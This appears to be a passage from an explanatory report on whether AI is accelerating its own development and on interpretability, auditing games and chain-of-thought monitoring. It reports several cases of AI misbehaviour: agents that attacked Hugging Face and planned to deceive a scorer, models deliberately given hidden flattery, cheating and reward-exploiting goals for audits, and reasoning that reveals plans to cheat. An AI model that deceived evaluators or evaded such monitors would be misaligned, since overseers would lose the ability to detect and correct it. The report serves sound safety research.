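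People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include a blacksmith's hammer. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened yet.

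### Good's argument and Drexler's reply

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

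The conclusion doesn't follow, because Good doesn't establish how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to design. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues argue more generally that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

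Drexler (2019) raises a different objection in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He accepts that AI could speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion, but rejects the idea of a single machine that keeps rewriting itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network designs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Engineers can automate these tasks one at a time, while people gradually move from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results. Progress per researcher could then speed up without any obvious limit, even though no system in the process is improving itself.

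Drexler also argues that the self-rewriting machine would be harder to build. Putting the whole research process inside one tightly integrated agent doesn't make any of the tasks simpler. Building such a machine would also first require AI that was already very good at developing AI. Its owners could use it to speed up their ordinary research, so they would have little reason to build it into an opaque agent.

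If Drexler is right, self-improvement is separable from agency, at least in concept, and showing that a self-modifying agent is impossible would not rule out an intelligence explosion. He thought belief in such an agent had made people complacent, because they were waiting for an invention that isn't necessary for rapid progress.

Drexler's account has held up in one respect, since the next Claude comes from a training run that a company organises, not from an agent that rewrites its own parameters. But the research workforce looks less like his collection of specialised tools. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Drexler also expected basic research to need little human intervention for safety, because its results need not affect the outside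 world directly, but the attack on Hugging Face began with agents taking an internal test.

### When does the loop speed up?

A simple model shows when each improvement would arrive sooner than the last. Software efficiency here means how much AI capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple to double the efficiency.

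Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research per month. To double efficiency again, the total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one did. The work also gets done twice as fast, so

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times the last.

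The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. They could take three years or a millennium, depending on r, and when r is near 1, a small change in it makes a big difference to the time required.

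When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about 3.4 years for r = 2. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case. No real system could reach infinite capabilities, since every computation requires some minimum amount of hardware and r would eventually have to fall. They are more interested in "self-sustaining acceleration", where progress gets faster even if nobody adds more staff or computers. This could happen for a while and then stop.

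Full automation is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for acceleration. If r were 0.5, progress might jump when AI took over all the research and then slow down with each doubling. Even partial automation could produce acceleration if the software improved research enough.

### Estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity, which they call the return to research. If progress and research effort both grow steadily, the return is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One estimate from 2024 is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, so efficiency triples. The number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3 times. Taking research effort as tripling each year too gives

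r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

This estimate is exactly on the boundary in the table, but it is too rough for us to conclude that the true value is. Other researchers have estimated that efficiency grows by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, by 3.5 times when all stages of training are included, or by 10 times. With the same growth in research effort, those figures would make r about 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1, so the loop could do anything from slowing down to speeding up dramatically.

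The growth of research effort is also uncertain. It should be an average of the growth in staff, in computing power for experiments and in computing power for AI researchers, weighted by how much companies spend on each, but the companies haven't published those amounts. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour is now growing that fast and is a substantial part of research, total effort is growing faster than threefold. The true return is then lower than 1, unless efficiency has also started to improve faster.

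### Harder ideas and scarce computers

In most industries, each new idea takes more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors, which finds that steady progress has needed ever more research. Thorstad has argued against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. He thinks it relies on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't adequately supported, and one of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find.

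The usual reply is that a discovery in AI, unlike a better variety of wheat, can add to the research effort that produces the next discovery, so progress could speed up even though ideas are getting harder to find. The model already allows for harder ideas. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last but less time. The reply doesn't show that r is above 1, so Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence still applies.

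Computing power is a more specific obstacle. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. By one estimate, OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

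A variation on the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI labour and experiments contribute equally, so that doubling AI labour alone multiplies research effort by only √2, an increase of about 41%. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. If extra labour is useless without extra experiments, no value of r is high enough. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well companies can substitute labour for experimental computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

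People who expect acceleration can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can catch bugs before a run starts, test ideas on smaller models and drop bad ideas earlier. This might save a lot of computing power, but it would not help with methods whose benefits appear only in very large models. Such methods may be important, since one study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss suggests that efficiency has improved faster at large scales than at small ones.

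A company with better models can also earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate loop, and consider it obvious that individual companies already benefit from it. But chips, power stations and data centres take much longer to build than software, and politics can break the loop. In the United States, local opposition led to at least 20 data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

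Data could also run short, if progress depends on material that AI can't produce itself. Human judgement could run short too, if AI can carry out experiments but can't tell which ones are worth doing.

### Spurts and narrow progress

AI may also get very good at improving one part of the process while another part stays the same. Suppose training a model costs $10 million, half for a part that AI can improve and half for a part that it can't. Even if AI makes the first part free, the total falls only to $5 million. Efficiency doubles and then stops improving until somebody improves the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some processes also have a natural limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become only twice as fast on that chip.

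An acceleration could also be narrow because AI can learn most easily from tasks that a computer can score, such as making code faster or proving theorems. AI could then keep getting better at improving training algorithms without getting much better at managing a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues would call this an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities but not in "broad" ones, which matter for the economy.

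They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would matter less economically, but it might not be much safer. A computer can check whether a program has broken into a server just as easily as it can check whether a program runs faster, so hacking could also improve quickly. Progress could also spread if a narrow system discovered, for instance, how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything else.

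### What the companies count

Most measurements of AI's contribution to AI research come from the AI companies themselves, including every figure in this table. The last figure comes from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

| Measure | Starting point | Latest value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Who wrote the code |
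| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Volume of code |
| Output with AI compared with output without it | No AI | About 4 times, March 2026 | The opinions of 130 research staff |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Results on one optimisation task |
| Better next step than a researcher chose | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Judgement at 129 moments in real projects |
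| Research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | How much direction people give |
| Share of research computing power running coding models | Six months earlier | 100 times as large, July 2026 | Resources used |

Claude's share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's main codebase, is the best-known figure but one of the least informative about speed. Claude counts as the author even if an engineer decided what the code should do, rejected two earlier versions and spent an afternoon checking the third. Its share also rises when it writes code that nobody would otherwise have written, which doesn't get existing projects finished sooner. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have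 needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody was going to spend that long on them.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. It believes the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the fourfold increase its staff estimated. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the fourfold estimate is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers in general found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An influential 2025 study, which predates the latest agents, found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

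Greatly speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole job only modestly. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time. If AI reduces that to nothing, the researcher finishes in 60% of the time, so the work goes only 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become the slowest step. The company therefore has Claude review code as well. It calculates that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

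### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model, and must make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the program, times it and tries again. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 fell slightly short of that speedup in May 2025, and less than a year later Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup 13 times as large.

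This is strong evidence of improvement at a real research task, but the 52-fold speed-up applies to the program, not to Anthropic's research. If optimising programs were 5% of the company's research work, doing it instantly would speed up the research as a whole by about 5%. The starting program also had a lot of room for improvement, more than a program that experts had already spent months optimising would have. Cunningham and colleagues mention a model that treats AI research as apple-picking, in which an AI system quickly collects the low-hanging fruit and then makes little further progress.

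Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic searched its records for moments when a researcher working with Claude went wrong, such as by pursuing a mistaken theory about why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

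The test used only moments where the researchers' choices were known to be flawed, so beating those choices 64% of the time doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. The comparison between models is more useful because all of them were tested on the same moments. It shows improvement, at least as judged by a model from the same family.

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed and tested all their own ideas, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,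 and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Agents can search for ways to improve a score once people have turned a research question into one, but much of the difficulty of research lies in finding a score that is worth improving.

Other tests show the same unevenness. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but still fail most of the time on complex debugging problems.

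### How much of the work does Claude lead?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development. Mint describes the six-level scale it uses, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0, the lowest level, AI plays no part. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

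In August 2026, more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5 and 26% was at AL4, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages in July and sorted them into categories, with 378 in the most detailed grouping. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level.

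The index covers much more of the research process than a coding test does, but it has its own weaknesses. The models that do the work also rate it, and lenient ratings would raise the score. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how much changed. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up at once. The index also measures autonomy, meaning how little direction Claude needs, rather than how much faster the work gets done.

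Few outsiders have been able to check such claims. METR reviewed an earlier one, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show what the models were unable to do. Anthropic had also surveyed its staff, and METR asked it to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered whether the model had less than a 50% chance of replacing a researcher at the company's L4 grade within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. Anthropic now plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its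 research and development*.

### Can models improve other agents?

Some evidence doesn't depend on the developers' own tests. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, tested whether models can improve another agent's harness. The researchers gave each model a simple agent and asked it to rewrite the agent's instructions, tools and other code. The model could not change the agent's underlying AI model or how the tests were scored.

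The work resembles real research in that good evidence is hard to get. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so one harness may look better than another only by chance. Each model could run the practice cases only about four times in total across all its new versions, so it had to decide which versions to test and how thoroughly. It then chose one version, which the researchers scored on cases the model had never seen. They kept those cases on a separate server, so the model couldn't raise its score by tailoring the harness to them.

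The score is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. If the original agent solved 40% of the cases and the new one solves 70%, for example, the score is

(0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5.

Five models from three companies worked on four agents, in 111 scored runs. Average scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.63, and the lowest is too close to zero to count as a real loss. Claude Opus 5 got the highest score on three of the four agents, with 0.63 for answering questions about office documents, 0.48 for research in a fixed collection of texts and 0.29 for working at a computer's command line. The fourth agent didn't work at all at first, so the models had to build it more or less from scratch. GPT-5.6 Sol got the highest score on that one, 0.49.

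These gains are substantial, but the agents were easy to improve. Ursekar and colleagues deliberately left them untuned, and the agents initially performed no better than the weakest publicly available alternatives. The benchmark therefore measures how well models can fix a naive design, not whether they can improve the best one. The models also rarely examined the detailed records of failed attempts, where a human engineer might start, and doing so wasn't associated with a larger gain.

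No model in the benchmark improved itself, so the results are not evidence for or against a self-improvement loop. Researchers could test for one by letting a model improve the harness it works in, having it use the better harness to make the next round of improvements, and measuring whether the gains grow or shrink from round to round.

### Is progress feeding on itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available evidence in a rough calculation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

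return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

They take the return to research as 1. Epoch's data imply that the effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

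To estimate the actual effect, they look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period and use Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold benefit at the end. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9%, well short of 15%, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

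With these numbers, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. If Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last. The rapid progress of recent years is consistent with this, because the companies have kept adding both. The faster growth in task horizons since 2024 is also consistent with it, because that growth could come from larger budgets as well as from AI's help.

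However, the answer depends on the return to research, which is uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research effort grows threefold, the return is 2.1 and the product rises to about 1.18, which is enough for acceleration. With a twofold benefit to researchers, the top of METR's survey range, the product would fall to about 0.59. Nobody can currently rule out either the high return or the low benefit.

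An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of those last 4 added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of the older models was much use for research.

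Anthropic argues that progress would go on compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. Most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude can do more and more of that work. Amdahl's law suggests a limit to this. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and people can't do it any faster, automating everything else makes research at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but research would not keep speeding up unless AI also took over the last 5%.

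Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast concerns a different event, which could happen without any lasting acceleration if r is below 1.

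Better data would narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They would also like randomised trials that give some researchers a newer model and others an older one. The calculation depends on what one more step in capability adds, which a comparison between researchers with and without AI doesn't measure.

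## Does opacity add to the danger, and can it be measured?

As Claude takes over more of Anthropic's research, the company relies more on a system its own staff only partly understand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it used those words or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Developers choose the design, data and training method, but the model's mechanisms emerge during training, which Amodei compares to growing a plant on a trellis.

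### Four things "interpretable" can mean

Interpretability is the opposite of opacity, but people use the word for several kinds of knowledge. The table separates four of them, using the example of a system that decides on mortgage applications.

| What people know | Example | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The internal mechanism | How the network turns income, debts and postcode into a score | What it will decide in an unusual case, if the calculation is too long to follow |
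| The true reason for one decision | It refused this applicant because of a late payment | What matters in other applications |
| How it will behave | Which of next month's applicants it will refuse | Why it will refuse them |
| When it is misbehaving | Its written reasoning mentions an applicant's religion, so a reviewer steps in | Whether religion also affects decisions when the reasoning doesn't mention it |

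People can have one kind of knowledge without the others. The programmers of a chess engine know its mechanism completely but usually have to run it to find out its next move. A dog's owner can predict that the dog will bark at the postman without knowing anything about its brain.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an example of a well-supported explanation without a known mechanism. The researchers asked Google's Gemma-3-27B model to explain a program containing a function that picks a random whole number. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The program called the inputs "max" and "min", as if they were the ends of the range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. The original names had caused the mistake,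 although the experiment doesn't show how they affected the network.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer that further question. Amodei describes how researchers traced a model's answer to a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern of activity for Dallas triggered one for Texas, which combined with the pattern for "capital" to produce "Austin".

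### Opaque to whom?

How opaque a system is depends on who is looking and what tools they have. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours and measured how often an AI investigator could find them. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. When the investigator could only chat with the model, it identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With the same model, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when it also had a tool that made the model continue from many different opening words.

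Opacity also depends on who has access. A company can make a model more opaque to its customers by hiding the model's written reasoning, even if its own engineers can still read it.

### What opacity adds to the danger

Opacity hides dangers but doesn't cause them, so removing it doesn't make a system safe. A computer worm may consist of a few hundred lines of code that any programmer can understand. But it copies itself to every machine it can reach, and knowing how it works won't stop it from shutting down a hospital's computers.

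Post offices sort handwritten envelopes with neural networks, though nobody can fully explain why a network read a particular squiggle as a 7. Post offices can trust these networks because they can count the errors on millions of letters, and a mistake usually delays a letter by only a day or two. The networks also have no aim that they could advance by reading well during tests and badly afterwards.

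An AI agent with a bad goal might behave well in tests to hide that goal. Observers could tell it apart from a safe system if they understood why it behaved well, but opacity prevents that. Opacity therefore matters most when the system is also an agent, and it increases the danger only if there may be something bad to find. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

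Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. People can trick a model into giving dangerous information in many ways, and developers can currently discover each one only by trying it. Amodei hopes that tools for looking inside models will let developers find out what dangerous knowledge a model has and block such tricks systematically.

He also thinks opacity has polarised the debate about AI risk, because it hides evidence that could persuade either side. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model thinking about either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did plan to deceive a scorer. Investigators learned this from what the agents had written, without having to understand the networks that produced it.

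### Does safety depend on interpretability?

Amodei wanted something like a brain scan for AI models that would probably find faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers could then correct the faults and scan the model again. Anthropic's researchers had already found more than 30 million "features", or patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei expected it to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

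Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks interpretability tools are useful but doubts that they will become reliable enough to rule out deception. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be informative, but researchers who find none may have missed it. They have no known correct answer to compare against, so they can't tell whether they have understood 90% of a model or 99%, or whether the rest matters. Networks also store many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, and may contain many special-case rules that current tools describe poorly. A capable system might also learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools give misleading results.

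Tests of behaviour can't rule out deception either, but researchers can improve them without looking inside the network. They can ask many copies of a model the same question separately and compare the answers, or edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. Interpretability would then be one layer of protection among several. Two checks that each miss 30% of faults will together miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same faults.

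Amodei's and Nanda's positions are partly compatible, because a tool could find most problems without finding nearly all of them. A scan that caught 95% of hidden faults would be excellent for improving a model, but much less reassuring as the only check on a system that could do catastrophic damage. The exception would be a system with no goals to hide, which is the aim of some proposals for honest, non-agentic AI.

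Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team has accordingly stopped trying to understand models completely and now tests its methods on measurable tasks connected to safety. He cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises when it is being tested, where a simple way of altering the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

### Testing whether an explanation is true

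A convincing explanation may still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning. To establish faithfulness, researchers need a test that the explanation could fail. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular methods for explaining a network's decisions produced much the same output even after the researchers replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, so those explanations could not have been about what the network had learned.

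A simple way to test a model's explanation is to change the input and see whether the explanation accounts for the result. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding the word "grayish" changed the model's prediction from 99.8% "neither" to 93.8% "follows", but its explanation didn't mention the word, so the explanation was unfaithful. However, a model could always pass this test by mentioning every word it had read, so a good measure must also penalise it for citing things that made no difference.

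*Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this by measuring the correlation between how much each concept affects the model's answers and how often its explanations cite that concept as a cause. Suppose changing the postcode on a mortgage application changes the decision 60% of the time, changing income 10% of the time, and changing savings never. If the explanations cite postcode 10% of the time, income 90% and savings 80%, the correlation is about −0.96, so the explanations are badly misleading.

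A high correlation doesn't guarantee full disclosure, though. If the effects were 60%, 30% and 0%, and the explanations cited the same concepts 6%, 3% and 0% of the time, the correlation would be 1, even though the model would have left out the postcode in 94% of its explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by a more practical standard, whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Their software ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, looked for unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted the behaviour as changed if the edit had shifted its frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as unchanged if the shift was 15 points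 or less, and they left out the cases in between.

In some runs, Opus could use one of three tools for reading the other model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into features, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and an activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about it. None of the three improved Opus's predictions. Their output almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but it rarely connected them. When an edit did change behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The grid-world probes of Arghal and colleagues had a similar weakness, since they could find information without showing that the model used it.

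This is a serious result for anyone hoping to use these tools for everyday explanations, and it also held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. But nobody had trained the models to hide the behaviours, and the transcript often contained useful clues, which left less for the tools to add. The researchers also excluded tools that alter a model's internal activity, because using one would be close to running the experiment rather than predicting its result.

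Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour, and the models' predictions improved even on prompts from a different source. People may therefore be able to predict a model's behaviour better by asking the model, without learning anything about its mechanism.

### Auditing games

Auditing games test whether people can discover a model's hidden goals. One group gives a model a secret behaviour or objective, and other people try to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting faults in how people reward it. Three of four teams discovered the objective. Amodei describes an exercise of this kind at Anthropic and says that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

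Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because nobody can search for a secret they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

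| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically generated passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatically generated prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatically generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

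The three best tools treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation was especially good at exposing a model that secretly gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while behaving normally with everyone else. When it had to invent users, they claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a reason to test how the model treated such people.

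Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity generally did worse than these black-box tools, though they still helped with some models. A sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's success with the model that opposed AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. In other cases a tool provided the right evidence, but the investigator didn't see what it meant. For example, one tool found features related to programming competitions in the model that faked solutions, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles.

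Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The investigator did worst with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded with these models 22.2% of the time, averaged over all the tools.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden fault. Suppose one new model in ten has such a fault, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of having a fault. If the audit finds only 22.2% of faults, the chance is about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%.

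A real audit could be harder or easier than the benchmark. Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, and the investigator's allowance of ten guesses was generous. A company wouldn't know whether its model had a hidden fault, and the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in an ordinary model. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training, because brief training on one behaviour can leave clear traces inside a network. That could explain why the same kinds of tool helped more in auditing games than in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on ordinary behaviour. But a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better.

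### Monitoring what models write

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behavior from its chain of thought and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers. A model may write down a plan to cheat long before its actions look suspicious.

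In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that announcement, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses some of them, says that a separate monitor sees the reasoning but not the final answer. In an intervention test, researchers give a model questions with and without an outside influence, such as a hint, and the monitor has to recognise its effect in the reasoning. A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a property of the final response, such as whether it will be harmful.

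The main score is

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity,

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of good behaviour gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything gets zero, because its specificity is zero, and one that tosses a coin gets 0.25.

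*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses this score and describes monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities. But the score depends on the monitor, since a better one might understand reasoning that a weaker one can't. Success rates in auditing games depend on the auditor in the same way.

A different formula allows for answers that a hint did not influence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of successes that the monitor attributes to the hint by the smallest share that the hint could have caused, and caps the score at 1. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without a hint and 80% with one. At least half of its successes with the hint are due to the hint. If the monitor attributes 40% of them to it, the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Unlike g-mean², this formula has no penalty for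 false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get a perfect score.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use an AI model to rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored highly. But reasoning can be clear and complete without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A student who copied an answer, for instance, could still write out a valid proof afterwards. Emmons and colleagues recommend their measure for tracking how models reason by default, alongside tests of models that deliberately try to evade monitoring.

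### Could written reasoning stop being useful?

Guan and colleagues warn that monitorability may be fragile, because new training methods, different data or larger models could reduce it. Gizmodo reports that in OpenAI's tests, monitorability was substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models.

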